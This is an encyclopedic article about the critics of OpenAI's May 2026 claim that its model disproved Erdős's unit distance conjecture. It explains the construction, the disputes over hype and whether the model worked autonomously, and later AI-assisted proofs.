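# Critics of the claims made for OpenAI's 2026 unit distance result and for AI mathematics

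## The announcement and the objections to it

In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős proposed the unit distance conjecture, which concerns points in a plane. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, announced that one of its unreleased AI models had disproved it. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and found it correct, and the announcement's main critics accept it. They dispute OpenAI's account of how the model found the proof and what the proof implies about AI outside mathematics. Some also object to companies publishing mathematics by press release.

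### The unit distance problem

The unit distance problem is to find the largest number of pairs of dots that can lie exactly one inch apart on a sheet of paper, for a given number of dots. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* uses nine dots as an example. Nine dots in a row, spaced an inch apart, make eight such pairs, and a three-by-three grid makes twelve. In general, n dots in a line give n−1 pairs, and a square grid of n dots gives about 2n.

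Erdős saw that a grid can have more pairs of points at distance one when its points are closer together, because some diagonal distances then equal one. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's math breakthrough played to AI's strengths* explains this with Pythagoras's theorem. If the spacing is one fifth of an inch, a point five steps to the right is an inch away, and so is a point three steps right and four up, since 3² + 4² = 5². Counting mirror images, a point well inside the grid has twelve neighbours at distance one, compared with four when the spacing is one. A spacing of 1/√65 gives sixteen, because 65 is a sum of two squares in two different ways (1 + 64 and 16 + 49). But those neighbours are more steps away, so more of them fall outside the grid when a point is near the edge. On a 16-by-16 grid, a spacing of 1/5 produces 976 pairs and a spacing of 1/√65 only 912.

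Erdős's best compromise gives about n^(1+C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant and log log n is the logarithm of the logarithm of n. If x stands for C/log log n, the count is n times n^x, so n^x is (up to a factor of two) the number of neighbours that a typical point has. That number stays at four in a plain grid. In Erdős's grid it grows without limit, but more slowly than any fixed power of n, even n^0.001, because x shrinks towards zero.

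As Sawin (2026) recounts in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem*, Erdős conjectured that his own formula was the best possible, and sometimes made the weaker guess that the maximum is at most n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) is any quantity that shrinks to zero as n grows.

Erdős kept returning to the problem. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), the companion paper released with OpenAI's announcement, reports that the prize for a proof or disproof was $300 in 1982 and $500 by 1995. Noga Alon, who heard Erdős raise the problem in lectures, thinks it fair to say that every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had thought about it. Most of them believed Erdős, and they had better reasons than the lack of progress. Alon, Matija Bucić and Lisa Sauermann had proved that for almost all other ways of measuring distance in the plane,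 the maximum number of unit distances among n points is no more than about n log n, which is well within the conjectured bound.

Nobody could prove it for ordinary distance, though. Erdős showed in 1946 that the count cannot exceed a constant times n^(3/2), using little more than the fact that two circles of radius one cross in at most two points. Joel Spencer, Endre Szemerédi and William Trotter lowered the exponent to 4/3 in 1984, and nobody has lowered it further since.

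### What the model proved

OpenAI's *Planar Point Sets with Many Unit Distances* (2026) proves that, for some fixed number δ greater than zero and infinitely many values of n, n points can be placed in the plane so that at least n^(1+δ) pairs are at distance one. Erdős's extra exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, while δ stays fixed, so the new arrangements eventually have more unit distances than his, and both versions of the conjecture are false. A construction that disproves a general claim in this way is called a counterexample. The model built this one by generalising Erdős's grid to a lattice in many dimensions and projecting that onto the plane.

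The model's proof gives no value for δ. A simple choice of parameters in the companion paper yields about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Will Sawin, a Princeton mathematician and one of that paper's nine contributors, raised this to 0.014 almost immediately. By late May, people on mathematics forums, partly with ChatGPT's help, had raised it to about 0.0358, according to the running table in *Erdős unit distance exponent*.

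These statements are about enormous n. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, notes in *A digestion of unit distance constructions* (2026), on the blog What's new, that the constant in Erdős's formula can come as close as one likes to the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. With that constant and Sawin's 0.014, the two formulas cross, very roughly, when n has 10²¹ digits. For small n, the square grid still gives more unit distances. Understanding AI drew a pattern of 1,345 points on a similar plan to the model's and counted 5,916 unit distances, against 7,632 for a grid of 1,296 points. This does not weaken the theorem, because Erdős's conjecture is about what happens as n grows without end.

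The maximum number of unit-distance pairs among n points is still unknown, though the gap between the bounds has narrowed. In July 2026 the best exponents were 1.0358 for the lower bound and 4/3 for the upper, and What's new gives a reason to expect the upper bound to be hard to lower. If the unit circle in the problem is replaced with a parabola, n^(4/3) is the right answer, so any proof of a lower upper bound must use a property that circles have and parabolas lack. Whether the model "solved the unit distance problem" therefore depends on which question is meant. It settled the question with the prize attached but did not determine the maximum. Thomas Bloom, another contributor to the companion paper, writes there that the AI has "unambiguously" solved a $500 Erdős problem.

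The outside mathematicians checked the proof by reading it. A computer can also check every step of a proof written in the programming language Lean, but someone must first state the theorem correctly. Morrison, in *Erdős's unit-distance conjecture is false*, posed the disproof as a Lean problem and had to specify straight-line distance rather than the larger of the horizontal and vertical gaps between two points. Under the second definition, the "circle" of radius one is a square whose flat sides allow on the order of n² unit distances, so the conjecture fails for a trivial reason.

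### What OpenAI claimed about it

OpenAI (2026) presented the theorem along with much other material. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out long intermediate thinking, called its chain of thought, before it answers. OpenAI's *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Solution to the Unit Distance Problem* shows roughly what one looks like, although OpenAI labels the document a rewritten summary. In it the model tries one arrangement after another. The corners of a many-dimensional cube, flattened onto the plane, give only about n log n pairs at unit distance ("cute, but much weaker" than Erdős's grid). Other constructions fail in similar ways, and some pages later the model writes that number fields, the algebraic systems behind the eventual counterexample, "deserve a closer look".

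A scaffold is software around a model that directs its search, runs tools or checks its output. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes Liam Price, who left university before finishing, doing the same job by hand. He asks a chatbot for a proof, gives the answer to a fresh copy of the chatbot to check, and repeats this until he has something that looks workable. He practises on the Erdős problems, the open questions that Erdős posed or popularised and that Bloom catalogues at erdosproblems.com, where unit distance is number 90.

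With those terms in hand, OpenAI's claims of 20 May come to roughly this:

- For the first time, an AI had "autonomously" solved a prominent open problem central to a subfield of mathematics. The proof paper has the phrase "completely automated".
- The model was a general-purpose reasoning model. OpenAI had not trained it specifically for mathematics, had not put it in a scaffold to search through proof strategies, and had not aimed it at this problem in particular. It had run the model on a collection of Erdős problems as a test.
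- The proof "demonstrates the depth of reasoning these systems now support".
- Keeping a complicated argument coherent and connecting distant fields are useful abilities in biology, physics, materials science, engineering and medicine as well. OpenAI put them on its path towards automated research, and wrote that AI was about to take "a very serious role" in the creative parts of research, AI research above all.

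OpenAI also hedged, writing that the future of research "still depends on human judgment" and that the outside mathematicians' paper gave a much richer picture than the model's solution alone.

The theorem is about points in a plane, and its truth does not depend on who or what found it. A reader can accept the whole proof and still doubt that the model worked unaided, or that its skill with number fields carries over to medicine, because the proof contains no evidence about either. An announcement's framing is what it says or implies about a result's importance, origin and consequences, beyond the result itself. Hype is framing that claims more than the evidence supports. A correct result can therefore come with hype, and critics who allege hype have to support the charge claim by claim. Judging the model's independence requires a record of what people did before and after the run. Information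 about its training and its scores on unrelated tasks would help in judging its generality, and judging its usefulness in medicine would presumably require results from medicine.

"Depth of reasoning" is harder to assess. The proof is some evidence of it, since a shallow process rarely produces a long argument that survives expert checking. But people who had read the proof closely still disagreed about how deep it was.

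### The critics

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of AI companies' claims about language models, responded a day after the announcement in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines*. He called the result "Clearly impressive" and asked what anyone could infer from it. Outsiders did not know how OpenAI had trained the model, how it did on other tests or what it cost to run. They also did not know how many prompts OpenAI had tried and how many had failed, so, he wrote, "we have a numerator but not a denominator". Marcus did not suggest that the proof was wrong or the problem trivial. He concluded that the result was interesting but that its meaning in the real world was "anybody's guess".

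Most of that post is an email from Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University who also writes popular books about technology and work. Newport called AI's role in mathematics "genuinely important and exciting" and said that he could have moved faster on results of his own with the latest tools. He also gave OpenAI credit for a model that had managed with chain-of-thought reasoning, when earlier computer-aided work had mostly needed elaborate scaffolding. But he objected to the wider story. He compared such models to software that let architects design more daring buildings but was not a better architect than they were. He suspected that the exercise was more about marketing an expensive model than advancing mathematics, and he warned against generalising from mathematics and coding, which happen to suit language models, to everything else a business might want done.

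Newport's case leans on mathematicians whom OpenAI itself had approached. The company asked a number of outside experts to verify the proof, and nine of them wrote the companion paper, without OpenAI's direct involvement according to Scientific American. All nine accept the result, and several praise it warmly. Alon calls it "an outstanding achievement". Arul Shankar, a number theorist, credits current models with "original ingenious ideas". Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto, who had once looked for a counterexample himself and failed, would accept the paper for any journal. (In July he announced that he was leaving academia for a job at OpenAI, on the day he received the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics.)

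The doubts are in the same document, often from people who also admired the proof. Bloom writes that he was less surprised once he learnt that the model had found a counterexample, and less surprised still when he saw that it generalised Erdős's own construction. Tim Gowers, a Fields medallist at Cambridge and the Collège de France, at first misheard the news as a proof of the conjecture and spent an evening adjusting his view of the world. Learning the truth was "a big relief", but he still calls the result "a milestone in AI mathematics" and would have recommended it to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals, without hesitation. Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard points out that looking at one success leaves out all the times when AI has claimed a proof and been wrong, and she objects that the model's paper did not properly credit closely related earlier work. Victor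 Wang asks whether mathematicians who put their papers online for free ever meant them to be used for a company's headline results. These four are closer to expert reviewers than to opponents of the announcement, and OpenAI deserves some credit for linking to their reservations from its own page.

Michael Harris, a number theorist at Columbia University, writes the newsletter Silicon Reckoner, about what the technology industry wants from mathematics and what mathematicians could lose by providing it. He is also one of the 16 people who drafted the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, a statement dated 2 June 2026 and endorsed by the International Mathematical Union, the discipline's world body. The other drafters include historians, philosophers and computer scientists as well as mathematicians, and Harris described their relations to AI as "extremely varied".

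The Declaration grew out of a conference at Leiden University in September 2025, although it appeared thirteen days after OpenAI's announcement and can easily be mistaken for a reply to it. Harris first announced the drafting project on 28 October, within weeks of OpenAI staff having to take back a claim about other Erdős problems. The text mentions neither OpenAI nor unit distances. It objects to mathematics by press release and advises governments not to rely on it. Its drafters had been watching this practice for some time before the model found the unit distance result.

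## What a counterexample shows about mathematical ability

Bloom and Gowers both thought less was at stake once they knew that OpenAI's model had disproved the conjecture rather than proved it. Their reasons concern how the model's arrangement of points works and how much it differs from the grid Erdős used in 1946.

### From Erdős's grid to number fields

OpenAI explains Erdős's grid through the Gaussian integers, the numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. Plotted with a horizontal and b vertical, they form a square grid. Some ordinary primes are not prime in the Gaussian integers. For example, 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Multiplying a factor of 5 by a factor of 13 gives a point at distance √65 from the origin, such as (2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i or (2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i. The two choices of factor for each prime give four such points,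 and quarter-turns about the origin bring the total to sixteen. A point in a grid with spacing 1/√65 therefore has sixteen neighbours at distance 1.

Each new prime that splits in this way doubles the number of neighbours, but these primes get larger (5, 13, 17, 29, 37 and so on). The grid also needs roughly as many points as the product of the primes, or most of the neighbours fall outside it. So one doubling multiplies the number of points by 5, the next by 13, the next by 17, and the factor keeps growing. Erdős's extra exponent shrinks towards zero because a fixed exponent requires that factor to stay constant.

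The model got them by changing the number system while keeping the same primes. A number field consists of the fractions, the roots of some polynomial equation, and everything one can make from these by arithmetic. Its degree is the number of fractions needed to specify one of its members. The field built from the Gaussian integers has degree two, since specifying a + bi takes two fractions, a and b. In a field of degree 2f, a suitable prime breaks into 2f factors, which form f mirror-image pairs, so a single prime gives f separate choices. The number of combinations therefore grows exponentially with f, without the need for larger primes.

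Alon and colleagues give a simplified version of the proof in which the one prime is 101. It goes roughly like this:

1. Add i and the square roots of 5, 13, 17, 21 and 33 to the fractions, then keep extending to larger fields in which 101 still splits completely. The danger is that the integers of a larger field usually lie further apart, which would cancel the gain. A theorem of Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich from the 1960s guarantees an endless "tower" of fields in which this spread, measured per dimension, stays below a fixed limit.
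2. Combine the factors of 101 in many ways. A combination need not correspond to an actual number in the field, but the combinations fall into a limited number of classes, and dividing one by another from the same class does give a number. There are far more combinations than classes, so some class holds a great many. Each resulting number, divided by its own mirror image, has absolute value 1, just as (2 + i)/(2 − i) = (3 + 4i)/5 does among the Gaussian integers.
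3. Move to many dimensions. A member of the field has f different complex values, depending on how one reads the roots (√5 can stand for 2.236 or for −2.236). With those values as coordinates, the field's integers form a lattice. The fields in the tower have the convenient property that a number with absolute value 1 in one coordinate has it in all of them. Adding such a number to a lattice point therefore moves the point by exactly one in every coordinate, and a point well inside a box stays inside the box.
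4. Keep one coordinate and discard the others. Every lattice point in the box becomes a point in the plane, no two land on the same spot, and each of those steps becomes a distance of exactly one.

The box holds at most A^f points, and each point has on average at least B^f neighbours, where A and B are constants and B is greater than 1. B^f is therefore the same fixed power of A^f however large f gets, which contradicts Erdős's conjecture.

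The model's argument was more roundabout. It used many primes once each, though one prime used many times would have been enough, and it built its tower from extensions of degree three. Sawin noticed the shortcut after reading the argument, which the companion paper calls, in retrospect, "unnecessarily subtle".

### How many points it takes

Sawin thought that any δ extracted from the model's own argument would probably be very small. The simplified version gives a δ of about 6.24 × 10⁻³⁸. With that δ, n points have n^δ unit distances per point, which reaches ten only when n is near 10^(1.6 × 10³⁷). Sawin's exponent of 0.014 lowers this to about 10⁷¹ points, and the July record of 0.0358 lowers it to about 10²⁸.

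The figure of 10⁻³⁸ for δ reflects convenience more than the method. Alon and colleagues wanted a short proof, and any positive δ refutes the conjecture. In the simplified version, B exceeds 1 once a certain whole number passes 7.6 × 10¹⁷. They took the first whole number above that threshold, so their entire gain comes from rounding up. Doubling the number would raise δ by some eighteen orders of magnitude, to about 2.5 × 10⁻²⁰, which is still hopeless in practice.

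Once Sawin had written out a criterion with adjustable parameters, *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (2026) could treat improving the exponent as an optimisation problem over whole numbers. Its author claims no specialist knowledge of algebraic number theory. The hard part had been thinking that these fields were worth trying.

### Why a proof would have meant more

The reservation about the result, as Bloom, Gowers and others put it, amounts to an argument of this kind:

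1. One family of arrangements is enough to refute the conjecture. To prove it, a mathematician must rule out every arrangement there could be.
2. No known method comes near ruling them all out, so a proof would have needed a major new idea.
3. A solver with wide knowledge and great patience can find a construction without a major new idea, by trying many variations on known ones.
4. The model's construction is a variation on a known one, made with known tools.
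5. The result is therefore good evidence of knowledge and patience, and much weaker evidence of an ability to have major new ideas.

The first two steps are hard to dispute. The upper bound had not improved since 1984, and Erdős wrote that his conjectured bound would be very difficult to prove if it was true. Gowers had in mind a recent comparison with Larry Guth and Nets Katz, who nearly solved a related Erdős problem, which asks for the smallest number of different distances among n points. They used tools that nobody expected in the subject and that went on to solve many other problems, but even those tools did not solve the unit distance problem. When Gowers thought for an evening that an AI had proved Erdős's bound, he was imagining an idea at least as big as theirs.

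The step about patience is weaker. Gowers could picture a computer "trying lots of things and at some point getting lucky", though he added that he did not claim this had happened. It is hard to see how it could have happened in quite that way, because luck helps most when a solver can easily recognise a success. A mathematician who commented under Marcus's post said that the unit distance result felt like AI solving Goldbach's conjecture with a counterexample. That conjecture holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, so a counterexample would be a single even number, which a computer could check. But nobody can test the model's arrangement by counting the pairs at unit distance, since it has no advantage over a grid until the number of points is far beyond anything a computer can hold. The only way to know that the construction works is to prove a theorem about infinitely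 many fields, so disproving the unit distance conjecture required a general proof.

Almost everyone, including people at OpenAI, accepts that the tools were old. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads its work on mathematics, told Scientific American that the model had invented nothing fundamentally new and had "executed like an amazing mathematician". Coding theorists had been using towers of fields to build high-dimensional lattices for decades. The pigeonhole step resembles one by Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh. Shankar nonetheless counts two real changes of viewpoint. The first is that the model fixed the primes and varied the field, whereas Erdős had brought more primes into a single field. The second is that it moved up a tower of fields of growing degree, which Shankar thinks is much less common in problems set in a fixed number of dimensions. He calls the proof very "human", though extremely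 ingenious.

Shankar and Bubeck seem to agree on the facts but differ over whether a new combination of known tools counts as a new idea. Mathematicians have not usually been strict about this with each other. Daniel Litt, a Toronto mathematician who also checked the proof, compares it to Zeev Dvir's proof of the finite field Kakeya conjecture and Hao Huang's proof of the sensitivity conjecture, two well-known problems solved by short, clever arguments. Both of those are proofs rather than counterexamples, so a short argument can prove a conjecture as well as disprove one. If clever use of familiar tools made Dvir and Huang famous, the model presumably deserves some credit for it too. The Mathematical Association of America's *AI solves an 80 year old Erdos problem* grants that the model worked with ideas others had already explored, and continues: "If a grad student had done that, they would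 now be a celebrity."

A proof might also have been worth more to geometry, though that is separate from what it would have shown about its author. Bloom asks whether any given AI proof has taught mathematicians something new about the problem, and here answers with "a moderated yes". Geometers learnt that deep number theory bears on their questions, but they did not get the new geometric tools or structural results that a proof would probably have needed. Bloom expected number theorists to look closely at other open problems in discrete geometry, and they soon did. *The sharp exponent for the minimal distance problem* (July 2026) uses number fields of this sort on another such problem. Its author credits GPT-5.6 Pro, an OpenAI model, with the decisive idea that took the exponent from 4/5 to the best possible value of 2/3.

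Sawin tried the method on the distinct distances problem and on unit distances in three dimensions, and found serious obstacles in both. For distinct distances, each small prime contributes a factor only slightly above 1, and the growth of the discriminant outweighs the product of these factors.

### How hard it was to find

Learning what kind of answer the model had found "dampened" Bloom's surprise, though he calls the construction highly non-trivial. He lists what would have had to be true of a person who found it. A good mathematician would have to:

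- spend a lot of time on the unit distance conjecture in the first place;
- try seriously to disprove it, although Erdős had said so often that he believed it;
- think it worthwhile to spend a lot of time extending the grid to other number fields;
- know class field theory, the part of number theory that supplies the towers, well enough to see that existing theorems would finish the job.

The last of these is knowledge, and a model trained on most of the mathematical literature has plenty of it. A model also risks less than a professor with a career to consider when it spends time on the possibility that Erdős was wrong. The third condition is the most interesting, because a mathematician with good judgement had a reason not to meet it. As Sawin explains, the natural first attempt is to replace the Gaussian integers with the integers of another single field and let the region of points grow.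 For any such field, the prime number theorem then gives exactly Erdős's bound again. The calculation therefore gives no reason to expect a different field to do better, or to try a sequence of fields. The improvement appears only when the degree of the fields goes to infinity while the primes stay small.

Tsimerman's experience fits this account. Boris Alexeev had suggested that he look for a counterexample from a varying family of number fields, and he tried families of bounded degree. He also thought of letting the degree grow, but found it "a very scary dynamic" that takes a lot of time and often fails. The construction requires choosing the size of the primes, the size of the box, and the amount of splitting, and these choices trade off against each other. He warns that once a proof is finished, it is tempting to "declare it obvious after the fact".

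Wood makes the boldest claim on the other side. She believes the experts who wrote the companion paper would have found a counterexample if they had come together a month earlier to look for one and had spent as long on it as they spent reading the model's proof. She adds that without that proof nobody would have had a reason to assemble them. Nobody can test her claim now, and there are two reasons for caution. Her imagined group would already know to look for a counterexample, contrary to eighty years of opinion. The real group also contained so many number theorists because OpenAI needed people who could check number theory, so anyone gathering the same people in April would have had to guess that the answer lay there. Still, Tsimerman worked on the problem only briefly and alone, so his failure does not refute her, and a group that included Sawin might well have found a counterexample.

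Gowers tries to make this kind of question measurable. He and colleagues at Cambridge have been working on an informal notion he calls "Kolmogorov complexity modulo experts". (The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that produces it.) Under this notion, the difficulty of a proof is roughly the length of the shortest string of hints from which an expert could reconstruct it. Since an expert without the hints could in principle try every possible string, Gowers suggests measuring difficulty as 2^k + t, where k is the number of bits in the hints and t is the time the expert needs afterwards. On that scale, a ten-bit hint is equivalent to about a thousand guesses and a forty-bit hint to about a trillion, so replacing the hint with exhaustive guessing is much harder in the second case.

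For unit distances, Gowers's first hint is to look for a counterexample. That is nominally one bit, but it deserves more weight because it was so surprising; he had thought about the problem a little and never considered that Erdős might be wrong. Another very general hint is to go back to Erdős's grid and extend it. Sawin supplied a third, to try fields of increasing degree with prime factors of bounded size, and thought it would help a good deal but probably not reduce the rest to an exercise. Gowers, who describes himself as "speculating wildly", has the impression that the whole string of hints is fairly short and that the one leading to the Guth–Katz proof would be quite a bit longer.

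A small experiment soon after the announcement lends him some support. Understanding AI reports that Xiao Ma, a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Michigan, found that GPT-5.5, a weaker model already on general release, could also disprove the conjecture when given a hint of a few words. But the measure depends heavily on which expert is chosen. A number theorist needs little help with class field towers but might never have heard of the unit distance problem, as was true of Wood and Shankar. A combinatorial geometer would need a much longer string. Much of the difficulty lay in connecting the two subjects, and a measure that assumes the right expert from the start leaves that out.

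So the problem was probably easier than its reputation suggested, in the sense that a short route existed, though that does not make the discovery minor. Litt said that the model "got lucky" in hitting a case where experts had tried and missed something, but he also guessed that such cases would turn out not to be rare. Alon, who has spent much of his career in the field, saw less need for such explanations. He wrote that, whatever the reasons, the AI did "what lots of excellent human researchers tried and failed to do".

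### "Smarter" and the goalposts

Newport draws the broadest conclusion, that such results do not make models "smarter" than human mathematicians. He compares the models to architects' software, with Frank Gehry's Stata Center at MIT as his example.

The comparison suits much AI-assisted mathematics, including the kind of help Newport wishes he had had earlier, but it suits this result less well. Gehry decided what the building should look like, and the software worked out whether it would stand. In the unit distance case, people chose the problem, but the model came up with the design. Newport describes what the model did as a systematic application of existing techniques, and quotes Bloom on superhuman patience. Shankar, who read the edited chain of thought, saw the model run quickly through a wide range of ideas and then, once it reached the crucial one, work methodically towards a proof.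 He thought its strong preference for attempting counterexamples pointed to some mixture of good intuition, willingness to try long shots and a built-in bias towards constructions. Most people would count intuition, but not a bias towards constructions, as part of being "smart", and we can't tell the two apart from one successful run.

The question is harder to settle because nobody has said what "smarter" would mean. OpenAI's announcement uses the phrase "depth of reasoning", not "smarter", and a person can accept that the model reasoned deeply about number fields without ranking it above or below Gowers. Newport names no result that would change his mind.

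The blogger Nick Drozd accuses the doubters of moving the goalposts. The general complaint is that people name a feat that would show real ability, then decide it was never that impressive once a machine manages it. The model's result met Erdős's own standard, since he offered his money for a proof or a disproof, without preferring either. On 16 April, before the result, Bloom published a list of his top ten Erdős problems to show people who thought all Erdős problems were trivial that some were very hard. Unit distance was the only one he chose from discrete geometry. He expected AI to make progress on a couple of the ten eventually, but not within about a month.

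The charge does not fit Bloom very well, because he gradually became less surprised but went on calling the result surprising and impressive. It does not fit Gowers either. He felt relieved before he had seen the solution, so he was not searching a finished proof for weaknesses, and afterwards he still judged it worthy of the *Annals*, a standard that he said no earlier AI proof had come close to. The charge fits better with the commenter under Marcus's post, who thought the solution was about as difficult as AI's previous solutions to obscure Erdős problems.

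A fair answer to the charge is that people learn what a test measures partly by seeing how someone passes it. But anyone who gives that answer has to set a new test in advance. Gowers supplied one by betting that progress in AI mathematics was not about to plateau, and that AI would soon solve many problems that people would find "hard to explain away as easier than expected with hindsight".

### What AI proved afterwards

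The next famous result was a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns polynomial formulas that move the points of space around. The conjecture held that if such a formula never flattens space at any point (technically, if its Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant), then another polynomial formula undoes it. Adamczewski and Bloom recount in *FrontierMath Erdős* that on 19 July the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented an explicit counterexample in three dimensions and said that he had discovered it with Claude Fable 5, a model made by Anthropic. It was the kind of counterexample that sceptics had in mind, a formula that one can write down and check. But Terence Tao noted that month, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, that brute force was highly unlikely to find it, even though it was quick to verify.

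On 1 August OpenAI announced solutions to ten more problems, including the first non-sofic group (roughly, an infinite group that finite permutations cannot imitate) and a proof that certain Ramsey numbers grow faster than exponentially. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, Gowers (2026) asked whether language models are particularly good at counterexamples, and began by remarking that they also find proofs of difficult statements. But the two results he singled out still lean towards constructions. One shows that a strange group exists, and the other that the lines between a very large number of points can be coloured so that no triangle has all its sides in one colour. In August, one could still argue that AI was especially good at building unexpected objects.

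That case became much weaker on 6 October, when OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count 78 counterexamples among them, or 21%. Most of the rest prove or disprove universal statements by general argument. The most striking result concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose nontrivial zeros govern how the primes are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis (RH) places all these zeros on the centre line of a vertical strip. Until October, mathematicians could exclude them only from a narrowing sliver at the strip's edges. The model's 199-page proof excludes them from an eighth of the strip on each side. No example could establish this, because it is a claim about every zero. The number theorist Frank Calegari called it an intermediate result that "no one ever imagined would be proved without also getting RH".

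The October results also bear on the complaint about old tools. According to Leech and colleagues, the zeta paper contains a new sieve (a method of counting primes by elimination) but presents its main contribution as making two existing methods compatible. A major proof can therefore come largely from combining known methods. Some mathematicians still admired the results. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer recognised a favourite trick of his own, replacing one kind of geometric object with another, in the solutions to two unrelated problems, which he called "deeply creative". Tim Santens had thought of the zeta result as "complete science fiction".

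Later the same month, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as the company reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The result implies the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension, whereas human mathematicians had proved it in three dimensions only in 2025. This is close to what Gowers had feared for one evening in May: a proof of a positive statement that many strong analysts had worked on for decades.

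On 20 November Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. According to *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026), he released it as about 17 million lines of Lean code, and the maintainers of Lean's mathematical library confirmed that it was correct. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned about AI, on why this result differs from earlier ones. Yudkowsky says that until then one could reasonably ask whether AI was solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it. But people had been naming the Riemann hypothesis in advance for decades as the sign to watch for. That also answers the goalposts problem, since the test was chosen before the result was known.

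The Riemann proof is less clear-cut as evidence against Newport's comparison with architects. Alpöge is a professional number theorist and works for Anthropic. By his own account, he planned to combine two quite different ideas that already worked together in a simplified setting, and he steered the work towards the right version of the real problem. Claude then, in his words, "far outpaced me near the finish line". It proposed a chain of steps whose length grew as the square root of the size of the sum under study, which he expected to astonish fellow mathematicians. Alpöge therefore did the work of an architect, but Claude did some of it too, because it proposed the boldest part of the proof.

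The individual cases don't show whether AI favours counterexamples in general, so a count is needed. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often the titles and abstracts of maths papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. Within the top 300, explicit counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the results that people had obtained over the previous decade. Disproofs of every kind made up a third of each group.

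The ranking measures attention, which is only a rough guide to difficulty, and Binder compares two different periods. The AI share also overlaps with the tally by Leech and colleagues, so neither count independently confirms the other. The gap between a fifth and a quarter is too small to show that AI is worse at counterexamples than people, but it makes a strong AI bias towards counterexamples very hard to believe.

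The later results don't change what the unit distance proof showed when it came out in May. One model produced that proof, and most of the later results came from newer models. A cautious reader in May could reasonably have said that a disproof with known tools left open whether AI could prove the great positive conjectures. The mistake was to infer a lasting limit on AI from the style of that one result. Gowers had considered this inference, writing that perhaps there were simply "certain styles of problem" in which AI had a distinct advantage. He asked whether that would still be true in two years' time, doubted it, and bet that it would not. As late as 12 August, eight weeks before OpenAI released its 372 problems, he was arguing that models could not yet be better than people at everything in mathematics, since their speed would then have produced "much more of a flood of results".

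## Whether the model worked alone and who deserves credit

Several people usually contribute to a theorem, even one credited to a single person. Someone chooses the problem, someone finds the idea and writes a proof, and others check, improve and explain it. OpenAI said its model had solved the unit distance problem "autonomously". Newport, in the email that Marcus published a day after the announcement, credited mathematicians with a much larger part in the solution. OpenAI's own paper contains enough of the record to settle most of this disagreement.

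### The choice of problem and the prompt

People chose the problem. Erdős posed it, and OpenAI staff included it in the collection of Erdős problems on which they tested the model. OpenAI concedes this in general terms near the end of its announcement: "People choose the problems that matter". In the companion paper by Alon and colleagues, Litt writes that a human mathematician follows curiosity to a few questions and tries to understand them deeply, while the best autonomous AI mathematics so far had come from trawling through whole lists of problems and solving some of them.

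An AI wrote the prompt, which *Planar Point Sets with Many Unit Distances* reproduces in full. The prompt defines the number of unit distances, states the problem of whether Erdős's bound of n^(1+C/log log n) holds for some constant C, and sets out what a proof and a disproof would each have to establish. It then rules out partial progress as an answer, such as an upper bound slightly below n^(4/3), special cases or heuristic evidence. OpenAI adds that this paragraph of the prompt doesn't reflect the mathematical value of partial progress, and that any improvement on 4/3 would be a major advance. The prompt contains nothing about number fields, lattices or Erdős's grid.

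The prompt also contains no coaching. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* describes a very different prompt, which OpenAI released with another result. That prompt included instructions to divide the work among up to 64 agents running in parallel and to spend at least eight hours before considering giving up.

The unit distance prompt may still have helped a little. Gowers's first hint to an imaginary expert was to look for a counterexample. The prompt doesn't give that hint, but it presents a disproof as being as likely as a proof, which hardly any mathematician believed. It also excludes partial progress, which ruled out the work on the upper bound that might have occupied a specialist for years. It is hard to say how much either mattered, but neither comes close to telling the model where to look, and a careful person stating an open problem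 might have written much the same thing.

The model's answer went further than the prompt required. An arrangement can refute the bound in the prompt by beating n^(1+C/log log n) for every constant C, even if its extra exponent shrinks towards zero. Levent Alpöge has a one-page disproof of this form of the conjecture, and Reservoir, an index of Lean packages, lists a computer-checked version. The model instead found a fixed extra exponent, as Erdős's prize required of a disproof.

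OpenAI doesn't say which AI wrote the prompt or what instructions people gave that AI. One reader, commenting on a blog post about who should be the paper's author, suggested crediting the person who prompted the AI to write the prompt.

### Newport's transcript and the model's answer

According to Newport, professional mathematicians found the counterexample in a long transcript of the model's reasoning, extracted the key parts and rewrote them as a shorter proof in a standard style. Someone who tries dozens of ideas without noticing which one works has not solved the problem, so if Newport were right that the mathematicians spotted the counterexample, they would have done a good deal of the solving.

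The published record contradicts him, because it shows that the model recognised the counterexample and proved that it worked. *Planar Point Sets with Many Unit Distances* includes the model's final response, which OpenAI says is reproduced verbatim, before any grading or rewriting. The response is a complete proof, roughly three pages long, with numbered equations. The model says that it will use "a standard form of the Golod-Shafarevich argument", carries out the full construction, and concludes that no constant C can satisfy the bound in the prompt.

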